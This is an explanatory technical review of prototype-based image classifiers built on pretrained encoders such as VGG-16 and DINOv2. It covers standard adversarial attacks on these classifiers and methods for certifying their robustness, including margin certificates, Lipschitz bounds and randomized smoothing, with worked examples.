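# Pretrained embeddings as the input to prototype-based classifiers, and their robustness to adversarial attack

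## How a prototype classifier uses a pretrained embedding

A prototype-based classifier compares an input with stored representatives of each class and gives it the label of the closest one. This approach is older than deep learning. Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen described in 1990, places a small set of labelled points among the training data, while the nearest-neighbour rule stores every training example. Part of the appeal is that a person can check a decision by looking at the stored image that determined it.

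A prototype classifier for images usually measures distances between embeddings of the images rather than between the images themselves. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder (or backbone) computes from an image. The encoder is a neural network already trained on a large image collection. It determines which images count as close, so it affects both the classifier's accuracy and how easily a small, deliberate change to an image can cause a misclassification.

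Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, in *IDEAL*, divide the work into two stages. An encoder f maps the image x to a vector f(x). A second component, the head, holds a set P of labelled prototypes and turns the distances between f(x) and the members of P into a label. The simplest head is winner-takes-all:

label(x) = the label of the prototype p in P for which d(f(x), p) is smallest.

A frozen encoder's weights stay fixed while the classifier is fitted to a new task. If the encoder is frozen and d is Euclidean distance, fitting consists only of choosing P. Practitioners freeze the encoder mainly to save computation and to keep features that serve more than one task.

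Angelov and colleagues report the distances behind one such decision. The input was a photograph of a ship from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. The three nearest prototypes were also ships, at distances of 28.1, 28.3 and 28.7, while the three farthest, a bird, a deer and a horse, were at about 53. These distances show a user which stored pictures produced the answer, but not why the encoder placed those pictures near the input. Angelov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

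### Why pixel distance fails

Suppose a strip of six pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the pattern by one pixel gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A person sees the same stripes, but every pixel has changed by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two strips is √6, or about 2.45. A uniform grey strip, with every pixel at 0.5, differs from both striped strips by 0.5 at each pixel, so its distance from either one is √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.22. If the original strip is the prototype for "fence" and the grey strip is the prototype for "wall", the nearest-prototype rule labels the shifted fence a wall. The same happens for any even number of pixels n, because the shifted strip is √n from the fence prototype and (√n)/2 from the wall prototype.

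According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026), Euclidean distance between images carries little meaning, so prototype classifiers usually embed the images with a deep network and place the prototypes in the embedding space. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the same reason for its own encoder, noting that nearest-neighbour methods tend to perform poorly on raw pixels.

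Even a crude encoder fixes the problem in this example. Let f be the number of places where neighbouring pixels differ by more than 0.05. The embeddings of the striped, shifted and grey strips are then 5, 5 and 0, so the shifted fence has the same embedding as the fence prototype. This works because the count discards the position of the stripes. Trained encoders also discard a lot of information, and what they discard depends on the task and images they were trained on.

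### VGG-16 and DINOv2

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the convolutional network now known as VGG-16. Its first layer slides filters of 3×3 pixels across the image, and each of the next twelve layers slides 3×3 filters across the output of the layer before it. Five steps along the way halve the resolution. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input. The first two output 4096 numbers each, and the last outputs 1000 scores, one for each class in the ImageNet recognition challenge. Training was supervised and used the challenge's 1.3 million labelled photographs.

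To reuse the network on another task, one removes the last layer and uses the 4096 numbers from the penultimate layer as the embedding. Simonyan and Zisserman did this on several smaller datasets, keeping the weights fixed and rescaling each vector to unit length. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so the embedding is roughly 37 times shorter than the image.

The phrase "VGG-16 features" can refer to different vectors. In *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, Angelov and Soares (2019) take the first of the two 4096-number layers, standardise each coordinate and then rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The resulting vector still has 4096 numbers, but these steps change the distances between vectors, so two papers that both report a VGG-16 prototype classifier may measure closeness in different spaces.

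Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) released DINOv2, a family of vision transformers from a later generation of encoders. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches (14 pixels wide in DINOv2), turns each patch into a vector, and mixes information among the vectors over many layers. An additional vector, the class token, comes to summarize the whole image and commonly serves as the embedding.

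The training is self-supervised and uses no labels. Two copies of the network, called student and teacher, receive different crops of the same photograph, and training adjusts the student so that its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In a second task, the student receives an image with some patches masked and has to match the teacher's output for the masked patches. Oquab and colleagues trained each of the smaller models to reproduce the output of the largest one, which is called distillation.

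DINOv2's training set holds 142 million images. The team started with curated collections and searched 1.2 billion web images for similar pictures. They included the full ImageNet collection unchanged, and the collections that guided the search included Caltech-101 and Oxford-IIIT Pet, two common test beds for prototype classifiers. Good DINOv2 results on those benchmarks therefore come from an encoder whose pretraining images were already weighted towards the benchmarks' subjects, although pretraining never used their labels.

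One term in the training objective spreads embeddings apart by penalising those that lie very close to their nearest neighbour in the same batch. Removing this term lowered average precision on Oxford-M, a benchmark for ranking images by similarity, from 63.9% to 55.6%. The accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet fell only from 85.8% to 85.3%.

The four DINOv2 sizes differ in embedding dimension, the number of coordinates in the vector. The table gives each size's ImageNet accuracy with the encoder frozen, for both a nearest-neighbour rule and a trained linear layer.

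| DINOv2 model | Embedding dimension | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Base | 768 | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| Large | 1024 | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Giant | 1536 | 83.5% | 86.5% |

The nearest-neighbour column is the better guide to how a prototype classifier would perform. Its values stop rising between the large and the giant model, but the models also differ in depth and training, so the table does not show the effect of dimension alone.

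An encoder that works well with a linear head may work poorly with a prototype head. In the same comparison, a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, reached 76.6% accuracy with a linear layer but only 49.4% with nearest neighbours. The embedding contained the class information, but the distances did not reflect it well.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a newer encoder, *DINOv3*, with 6.7 billion parameters, on 1.689 billion curated images and other data. It outputs 4096 numbers, as many as VGG-16's penultimate layer. The team also distilled it into smaller versions for ordinary use.

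### What a prototype can be

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, note that a prototype may be an actual training sample, the centroid of a class, or a vector learned from data. (The 128,000 "prototypes" in the DINOv2 training recipe are something else, the outputs of a layer that sits on top of the encoder during pretraining.)

A real example is the easiest to explain, because the program can display it. A class average is the mean of the embeddings of the class:

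p = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n.

The average of a class's embeddings usually corresponds to no real image. A class with varied members can have several averages, one for each cluster that an algorithm such as k-means finds among its embeddings. Angelov and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when the prototypes must be real images. On CIFAR-10, with a frozen vision transformer, cluster averages gave 95.59% accuracy. Replacing each average with the nearest real training image lowered this to 94.04%. A vote among the nine nearest real images raised it to 95.34%, but left nine images to inspect instead of one.

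A single method can treat a prototype as both a real example and an average. Angelov and Soares describe their prototypes as actual training images, chosen where the data are dense, but their update formula moves the stored vector each time another image joins the prototype's neighbourhood. The vector used to compute distances can then differ from the embedding of the image shown as the prototype.

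Learned prototypes are vectors that training adjusts, like the weights of a network. The 2017 network of Li and colleagues, which recognises handwritten digits, has fifteen of them in a 40-dimensional space. Its encoder is trained together with the prototypes, so it is neither pretrained nor frozen. Two penalties keep each prototype near some training example and each training example near some prototype. A decoder turns each prototype into an image. A final layer classifies a digit by weighting its distances to all fifteen prototypes. The nearest-prototype rule is the special case with one prototype per class and fixed weights. The network scored 99.22% on the test digits, against 99.24% and 99.23% for two similar networks without the prototype layer. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, so these scores are little evidence that a prototype network would also match ordinary networks on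 photographs.

Researchers disagree about whether a frozen encoder with stored examples counts as prototype learning. Le and colleagues exclude ordinary nearest-neighbour matching against a frozen gallery from their survey because the stored points play no part in training. *IDEAL* counts such systems as prototype learning if the prototypes were selected to represent the data.

Prototypes also differ in how much of the image they cover. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) tabulates fourteen models, of which only the digit network just described compares the whole image as a unit. Most of the others follow ProtoPNet, a 2019 design whose prototypes represent parts of an image, such as a bird's beak. A part prototype's score is that of its best match anywhere in the image.

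Whole-image prototypes use a single vector for each image, such as the 4096-number vector from VGG-16's penultimate layer or the class token from a DINOv2 model. Part prototypes need a vector for each location in the image. In VGG-16, these come from the last convolutional stage, which produces a 7 by 7 grid of vectors with 512 numbers each. A DINOv2 model produces a 16 by 16 grid of patch vectors for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

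### Measures of closeness

Write z for the embedding of the input and p for a prototype. Three measures recur in this literature:

- Euclidean distance: d(z, p) = √((z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + …)
- Cosine similarity: cos(z, p) = (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖), where z · p is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖z‖ is the length of z
- Cauchy similarity: S(z, p) = 1 / (1 + d(z, p)² / σ²), where σ is a width

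Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths, so the two measures can rank prototypes differently. For the embedding z = (1, 0), the prototype (3, 0) has cosine similarity 1 and lies at distance 2, while the prototype (1, 1) has cosine similarity 0.71 and lies at distance 1. A classifier that uses cosine similarity would therefore choose (3, 0), and one that uses Euclidean distance would choose (1, 1).

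The disagreement vanishes once all vectors have length 1. Expanding the square gives

d(z, p)² = ‖z‖² + ‖p‖² − 2 z · p = 2 − 2 cos(z, p).

Rescaling embeddings to unit length is a design choice that affects how they are compared. After rescaling, Euclidean distance falls exactly when cosine similarity rises, so both measures rank the prototypes in the same order and a winner-takes-all head returns the same label under either. Angelov and Soares use this relation to set the initial radius of a prototype's neighbourhood. They treat two vectors as similar if the angle between them is below 30 degrees, which means a distance below √(2 − 2 cos 30°), or about 0.52.

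Cauchy similarity turns a distance into a score between 0 and 1. If all prototypes share one width, the score falls as the distance grows, so the ranking is the same as with Euclidean distance. But xDNN gives each prototype its own width, so the ranking depends on the distance divided by the width, d/σ. A prototype at distance 2 with width 1 scores 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, while one at distance 3 with width 3 scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and ranks higher. Gaussian prototypes, each with its own spread, can change the ranking in the same way.

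### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The toy encoder from the fence example shows how an embedding can make this easy. If we alternately lower and raise the grey strip's pixels by 0.03, to 0.47, 0.53, 0.47 and so on, neighbouring pixels differ by 0.06, just over the threshold, and the count jumps from 0 to 5. The altered strip then has exactly the same embedding as the fence. Measured in pixels, though, it is only 0.07 from plain grey and 1.15 from the stripes, so a classifier working on pixels would still label it "wall".

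The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. In the usual formulation, which Khan and colleagues give, the attacker looks for the change η that maximises the loss L(x + η, y), a measure of how wrong the model is about the true label y, while keeping the size of η within ε. That size is measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ0 norm is the count of numbers changed. The ripple above has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03. Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a full colour image by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 11.6, so an ε of 0.03 allows much smaller changes under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞.

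Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. For an attack on a prototype classifier, a natural loss is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class minus the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Freezing the encoder during fitting doesn't protect against these attacks, because anyone who has its weights can still compute this gradient.

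The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image x in a single step, moving every pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of the loss gradient, which gives x + ε · sign(∇L). It takes little compute and is a weak attack, so a model that fails against it is not robust.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever the total change exceeds the budget, moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. Restarting from random positions within the budget makes the attack less likely to get stuck. PGD is the standard reference attack under the ℓ∞ norm.

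The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change to the input that causes a misclassification, whereas FGSM and PGD search for the most damaging change of a given size. It minimises the size of the change together with a proxy for how far the classifier scores the correct class above the others. The best-known defence it broke was defensive distillation. Proponents said distillation cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against it every time.

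AutoAttack runs four complementary attacks with no settings to tune, so a defender cannot make a model look more robust by configuring the attack badly. Khan and colleagues recount that Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, tested it on 49 published defences. Accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in thirteen cases and by more than 30 in eight. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly under attack, therefore depends on the attack used, and a weak attack inflates it. Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered inputs, so it does not vary with the attack.

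Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses one model to alter an input and then gives that input to another model, hoping both make the same mistake. Attacks on classifiers with pretrained encoders can fall between these cases. The weights of VGG-16 and DINOv2 are public, so an attacker who has never seen a company's prototypes may still have an exact copy of its encoder.

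An adaptive attack is designed against the whole system, including any defence. An attack computed against a linear layer and then tried on a prototype head over the same encoder is not adaptive, because it was computed without the distances that decide the label. A standard gradient attack is not adaptive either if the system's gradients are useless, as they are with the edge-counting encoder. On the grey strip, the encoder's count stays at 0 under any very small change, so the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the strip unchanged, and the classifier looks robust at ε = 0.03. An adaptive attacker would replace the hard threshold with a smooth ramp and start from a strip with a little random noise, and could then find the ripple.

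## Theory: from a margin in the embedding to robustness in the image

An attacker changes pixels, but a prototype classifier decides by distances between embeddings. Guaranteeing robustness to pixel changes therefore requires knowing how far the embedding can move before the label changes, and how far a small change to the pixels can move the embedding. The prototypes determine the first distance, which is easy to compute. The second depends on the encoder and is very hard to bound for a large pretrained network.

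### The margin certificate

Let z be the embedding of an image that the classifier labels correctly. Write d₊ for the distance from z to the nearest prototype of the right class, and d₋ for the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Suppose an attack moves the embedding by a distance s. By the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), the move lengthens the distance to the right prototype by at most s and shortens the distance to any wrong prototype by at most s. The label therefore stays the same as long as

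d₊ + s < d₋ − s, or equivalently s < (d₋ − d₊) / 2.

The margin is (d₋ − d₊) / 2. It is a certificate, meaning a proof that no attack can alter the prediction by moving the embedding less than this distance. If d₊ = 8 and d₋ = 10, the margin is 1. After a move of 0.9, the right prototype is at most 8.9 away and every wrong one is at least 9.1 away.

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proves this for every distance that comes from a norm or seminorm (a seminorm may assign length zero to a nonzero vector). The classifier has already computed both distances, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that the proof requires only the triangle inequality.

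Prototype classifiers often use squared Euclidean distance because it ranks prototypes in the same order as Euclidean distance, but it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In the example, half the difference of the squares is (100 − 64) / 2 = 18, which is not a safe radius; taking square roots first gives (10 − 8) / 2 = 1. The certificate also protects whatever label the classifier gives, so a misclassified image with a wide gap between the two distances keeps its wrong label under any perturbation the certificate covers.

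### The exact distance to the boundary

The margin is a safe radius but usually not the largest one. Take one right prototype w₊ and one wrong prototype w₋ under Euclidean distance. The label changes where the two squared distances are equal, so consider their difference at a point u:

g(u) = ‖u − w₋‖² − ‖u − w₊‖².

When the squares are expanded, the term ‖u‖² cancels and only terms linear in u remain. The boundary g(u) = 0 is therefore a flat plane (a hyperplane in more than three dimensions) at right angles to the line between the prototypes. At z, the value of g is d₋² − d₊². It falls fastest when the embedding moves parallel to the line from w₊ to w₋, at a rate of 2‖w₊ − w₋‖ per unit of distance. The distance to the boundary is therefore

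(d₋² − d₊²) / (2‖w₊ − w₋‖).

If the prototypes in the example are 12 apart, this gives (100 − 64) / 24 = 1.5. With w₊ at 0 and w₋ at 12 on a line, z lies 4.5 along the line and about 6.6 to the side. The boundary crosses the line at a right angle at 6, so the distance from z to the boundary is again 6 − 4.5 = 1.5.

The exact distance is never below the margin, as factoring the difference of squares shows:

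(d₋² − d₊²) / (2‖w₊ − w₋‖) = (d₋ − d₊)/2 × (d₋ + d₊)/‖w₊ − w₋‖.

The first factor is the margin. The second factor is at least 1, because the path from w₊ to w₋ through z cannot be shorter than the direct path. It equals 1 only if z lies on the segment between the prototypes, and it grows when both prototypes are far from z but close to each other. Voráček and Hein give an example with z at 0, the right prototype at 1 and the wrong one at 2 on the same line, so the boundary is at 1.5 and the margin is 0.5 (their proof has 1, but half of 2 − 1 is 0.5).

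With more than two prototypes, the nearest wrong prototype need not have the nearest boundary. If the example had a second wrong prototype, 10.5 from z and 18 from w₊, it would be farther from z than the first, but its boundary would be only (110.25 − 64) / 36 ≈ 1.28 away. One therefore has to compute the distance to the boundary for every wrong prototype and take the smallest. If the right class has several prototypes, the result is again only a lower bound, because an embedding that leaves the region of one may enter the region of another of the same class.

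Voráček and Hein compute the true minimum in that case by solving a small optimisation problem for each wrong prototype that could matter. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,280 prototypes, this took about 0.25 seconds per image under Euclidean attacks, and a simpler bound was exact for 73% of the correctly classified images. Their method relies on Euclidean distance between inputs and prototypes, and they proved that the exact computation is NP-hard for most combinations of other distances and attack norms, so no efficient general method is known.

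### One prototype per class is a linear classifier

The cancellation that makes the boundary flat also shows how a prototype head relates to an ordinary linear layer. Suppose each class k has one prototype pₖ. The squared distance from z is ‖z‖² − 2 pₖ · z + ‖pₖ‖², and ‖z‖² is the same for every class. Choosing the nearest prototype is therefore the same as choosing the class with the highest score

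pₖ · z − ‖pₖ‖² / 2.

This is a linear layer whose weights are the prototypes and whose biases are −‖pₖ‖² / 2. For the embedding (1, 0) and the prototypes (3, 0) and (1, 1), the scores are 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 and 1 − 1 = 0. The second score is higher, so the prediction is (1, 1), which is also the nearest prototype in Euclidean distance. With cosine similarity, the head is a linear layer with no biases, and its weights are the prototypes rescaled to unit length.

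Conversely, a linear layer can usually be converted into a nearest-prototype classifier. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the scores equally and leaves the decision unchanged. If the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, we can almost always choose that vector so that each class's bias equals −‖pₖ‖² / 2 plus a shared constant, where pₖ is the class's new weight vector. The pₖ are then prototypes that give the same label as the original layer for every input, though they may lie far from the embedding of any real image.

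Replacing a linear layer with one Euclidean prototype per class therefore adds no protection by itself. The boundaries are flat in both cases, and the formula for the distance to them is the same. A prototype head can still be more robust if its training puts the boundaries in better places.

The equivalence no longer holds when a class has several prototypes, because its region is then a union of flat-sided cells, which a single linear score usually cannot describe. It also fails when each prototype has its own width, as in xDNN, because the boundary between two prototypes of different widths is a sphere.

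### Certified classifiers that work on pixels

Without an encoder, z is the image itself and the margin is directly a radius in pixel space. Saralajew and colleagues tested this setting in 2020, mainly with generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), which learns its prototypes by minimising (d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋), a loss that favours a wide margin. On MNIST, with distances and attacks both measured in the ℓ∞ norm and an attack budget of 0.3, GLVQ had a clean accuracy of 96.3%. The margin certified 79.4% of the test images, and GLVQ still classified 83.6% correctly under a PGD attack, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

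The same experiment included robust soft learning vector quantization, which treats prototypes as the centres of Gaussian clouds and trains them with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks. Its clean accuracy was higher than GLVQ's, at 98.3%, but PGD reduced it to zero. Both models store labelled prototypes and compare distances, so the prototype form cannot explain GLVQ's robustness. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the difference to their different losses.

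The Euclidean results show how much a loose certificate can understate robustness. For a GLVQ model on MNIST, the 2020 paper reported a certified accuracy of 34.4% at a radius of 1.58. When Voráček and Hein computed the exact distances for GLVQ, they found that 67.1% of the test images were robust at that radius. They then trained prototypes to maximise a tighter bound instead of the margin and reached 73.0%, with 97.3% clean accuracy. The best deterministic certificate for a neural network in their comparison covered 62.8%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier that stored every training image reached only 47.3%.

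Pixel distance fails on natural images for the reason the striped fence illustrated. Voráček and Hein's pixel prototypes classified only 49.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and were robust on 41.9% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. One certified neural network in the same table had 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at that radius. The prototypes lost few of their correct answers under attack, so their robust accuracy was low mainly because their clean accuracy was low.

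### A certificate for weighted evidence

The margin certificate assumes that the nearest prototype alone decides the label. Many deep prototype networks instead add up evidence from several prototypes. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2025) derived a certificate for one such network in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*. Its stored points, called components, don't belong to particular classes. For each class, the network gives weight to the presence of some components and the absence of others. It scores the presence of component k as exp(−d/σₖ), where d is the distance to the component and σₖ is the component's width. Such a score, which falls with distance from a centre, is called a radial basis function (RBF).

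The proof again starts from the triangle inequality. A move of size s changes every distance by at most s, so it multiplies or divides each presence score by at most t = exp(s/σ), where σ is the smallest width. In the worst case, the evidence for the right class shrinks by this factor while the evidence for a rival grows by it. If classes use only the presence of components, the right class keeps its lead as long as p/t > q·t, where p and q are the scores of the right class and its strongest rival. This gives a safe radius of

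(σ/2) × ln(p/q).

With σ = 2, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the radius is ln 4, or about 1.39. With one component per class and equal widths, the formula reduces to (d₋ − d₊) / 2, the ordinary margin. When classes also use the absence of components, t is the solution of a quadratic equation.

This certificate can be very loose, because it assumes that all components have the smallest width and move in the most harmful way at once. The team trained small models on MNIST pixels and tested them at a Euclidean radius of 1, using AutoAttack to measure accuracy under attack.

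| Model on MNIST pixels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, two prototypes per class | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Component network, ordinary loss | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Component network, robustness loss | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |

The robustness loss trains the network to enlarge the certified radius. It raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 15.2% but lowered accuracy under attack from 68.1% to 62.8%. The model that best withstood AutoAttack would therefore rank last if these models were compared by certified accuracy alone.

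The team also put a component head on a pretrained convolutional encoder and reached 87.8% accuracy on a benchmark of 200 bird species. The robustness results do not extend to that network, because the analysis then applies only to changes in the embedding rather than to changes in the image. The bird model also used a different similarity score, because the team could not train exponential scores reliably on top of a deep encoder.

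### From the embedding to the image

The missing quantity is the encoder's stretch, or local Lipschitz constant, written L. It is the most that the encoder can move the embedding per unit of change in the image, near a given image x:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − y‖ for every image y near x.

If the head tolerates any movement of the embedding smaller than m, the whole classifier tolerates any change to the image smaller than m/L. This is because if ‖x − y‖ < m/L, then ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − y‖ < m, so the label stays the same. Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, state this as a theorem and call it "somewhat trivial", but it is useful because it turns a certificate about embeddings into one about images.

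Suppose the encoder in the running example has a stretch of 5. The margin of 1 then guarantees a radius of 0.2 in the image, and the exact distance of 1.5 guarantees 0.3. A common attack budget for small colour images is 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, which is almost nine times the radius of 0.2. For a margin of 1 to cover the full budget, the stretch would have to be below about 0.57.

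A Euclidean radius of 0.2 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2/√3072 ≈ 0.0036, so it covers every change of up to that amount per number. This is slightly less than one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

A small guaranteed radius does not prove that an attack exists. The direction in which the encoder stretches most may not lead towards the boundary, and the nearest boundary point may be a vector that no image produces, since real embeddings fill only a small part of the space. The distance to the boundary is therefore exact only in the embedding, and dividing it by L gives a lower bound on the distance in the image.

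### Why only the ratio matters

Multiply every embedding and every prototype by 2. All distances double, so no label changes. In the example, the margin rises from 1 to 2 and the stretch from 5 to 10, and the guaranteed radius is still 0.2. For any positive factor c,

(c × m) / (c × L) = m/L.

A large margin therefore doesn't show robustness by itself. In the ship example from *IDEAL*, the distances ran from 28.1 to about 53, so the margin can be at most (53 − 28.1) / 2, or about 12.5. Converting that margin to a radius in pixels requires a bound on how much the encoder stretches distances between images. Using margins to compare the robustness of VGG-16 and DINOv2 also requires this bound for each encoder, since their embeddings have different lengths and dimensions.

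Training an encoder to have a small stretch runs into the same difficulty. Khan and colleagues, who penalise large stretches during training, point out that a tighter limit on L also shrinks the distances used to compute the margin. Training therefore helps only if the stretch falls faster than the margin. An encoder that sends every image to the same point, for example, has a stretch of zero but cannot tell any classes apart.

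Some common preprocessing steps do change the ratio. Standardising each coordinate, as xDNN does, multiplies different coordinates by different factors. It enlarges a coordinate that barely varies across the training images, along with any movement an attacker can cause there. Rescaling each embedding to unit length removes movements that only lengthen or shorten the vector, and divides small sideways movements by the vector's original length. One should therefore measure both margin and stretch after these steps, on the vectors the head compares.

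### Certifying in a learned distance

We can do without L, the bound on how much the encoder stretches distances, by measuring the size of the attack in the embedding too. For a fixed encoder f, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ is a distance between images that satisfies the triangle inequality, so the margin is a valid certificate in that distance.

Voráček and Hein did this with LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. LPIPS uses the outputs of several layers of a fixed network, here the early convolutional network AlexNet. It rescales the vector at each image location to unit length and joins the results into one embedding. In the unweighted version they used, the distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings. Their classifier was thus a prototype head on a frozen, pretrained encoder.

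On CIFAR-10 it reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy under LPIPS, and it classified 70.3% of images correctly under an attack designed for LPIPS. A ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on perceptual attacks had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under attack. Part of Voráček and Hein's improvement came from using the fact that the embedding's coordinates are never negative and its pieces have fixed lengths, so the certificate can ignore boundary points that violate these constraints.

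The certificate covers every image whose AlexNet embedding lies within the stated distance of the original image's embedding. It gives no minimum for how many pixels an attacker must change, or by how much, to move the embedding beyond that distance. When Voráček and Hein attacked the same classifier in pixel space, its accuracy collapsed.

| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy | Euclidean budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
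| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

Only 5% of the images withstood attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, although 40.5% had an LPIPS certificate. So at least about a third of the test images had a valid certificate and still changed label under a pixel change of that size. The two results are consistent because AlexNet can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in LPIPS, which lets an attacker limited only in pixels move an image beyond the distance its certificate covers. A certificate in a learned distance is useful if that distance describes the changes an attacker can make.

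### Why the stretch of a large encoder is hard to compute

For a single linear layer, the stretch is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which standard software computes quickly. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a stretch of 1. If one function follows another, the stretch of the combination is at most the product of their stretches. The stretch of a plain network is therefore at most the product of the largest singular values of all its layers, a bound given in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026).

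This bound is valid but can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a stretch of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged and have a stretch of 1. The product is exact only when the most sensitive direction of each layer feeds into the most sensitive direction of the next. The embedding of VGG-16 comes after 15 layers with weights. If each had a stretch of 2, the bound would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768, and a margin of 1 would guarantee a radius of only 0.00003.

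Computing the true value is no way out. Khan and colleagues cite a proof that this is NP-hard even for networks with two layers.

Vision transformers such as DINOv2 are harder to bound, partly because they have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer has stretch a, the combination can have stretch 1 + a. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) applies this rule step by step to bound a whole transformer. A transformer with 12 blocks usually has 24 skip connections, so even if every layer had a stretch of 1, the bound would be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. The paper limits the bound by constraining the weights during training, which is not possible with a frozen, pretrained encoder.

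The second difficulty is self-attention, which a transformer uses to mix information among patches. The stretch of standard self-attention has no finite bound that holds for all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. It can be bounded near a particular input, but one such bound, reported by Luo and colleagues, contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of vectors that attention mixes. For DINOv2's 16 by 16 grid of patches plus the class token, n is 257, so the factor is 66,306 for a single attention layer, not counting the size of the inputs and weights.

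*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a more refined local bound that depends on how attention is spread over the patches. One of its terms vanishes when each patch attends to a single other patch, because a small change in the input then hardly alters the attention weights. A bound for the whole encoder still has to combine the bounds for many layers.

Measuring the stretch experimentally gives only a lower bound on L, while a certificate needs an upper bound. If a pixel change of length 1 moves the embedding by 6, then L is at least 6, but another change might move it by 60. Testing more changes, or using gradients to search for the worst one, can only raise the estimate. These measurements can rule out a certificate and are useful for comparing encoders, but they cannot prove robustness. For this reason, Khan and colleagues describe the robustness from their training method,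 which samples random changes, as empirical and not certified.

### Bounding the stretch by adding noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the analysis of layers altogether. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, replace the embedding f(x) with its average over many noisy copies of the image. If f always returns vectors of unit length and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the averaged embedding has a stretch of at most

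L = √(2 / (πσ²)) ≈ 0.80/σ.

The bound holds for any such encoder, however many layers it has. Two nearby images have heavily overlapping distributions of noisy copies, so their average embeddings cannot differ much. With σ = 1, a distance of 0.4 to the boundary in the embedding guarantees robustness within a radius of about 0.5 in the image. More noise lowers the stretch, but it also obscures the image and tends to pull the average embeddings of different classes together, which shrinks the margin.

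Pautov and colleagues tested the method on tasks with five classes and one or five labelled examples per class, using class averages as prototypes. Their encoder was a small convolutional network trained partly on noisy images. A program can only estimate the average from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Certifying one image took 0.04 seconds with 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. On 1.2% to 3.8% of the images, depending on the dataset and settings, the method could not determine the nearest prototype and gave no answer.

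Their formula for the distance to the boundary needs two corrections before reuse. It divides by the squared distance between the prototypes instead of the distance itself, as the derivation above requires, so it overstates the safe radius whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart. It also uses only the two nearest prototypes, although the boundary with a more distant prototype can be closer. Neither error affects the bound on the stretch.

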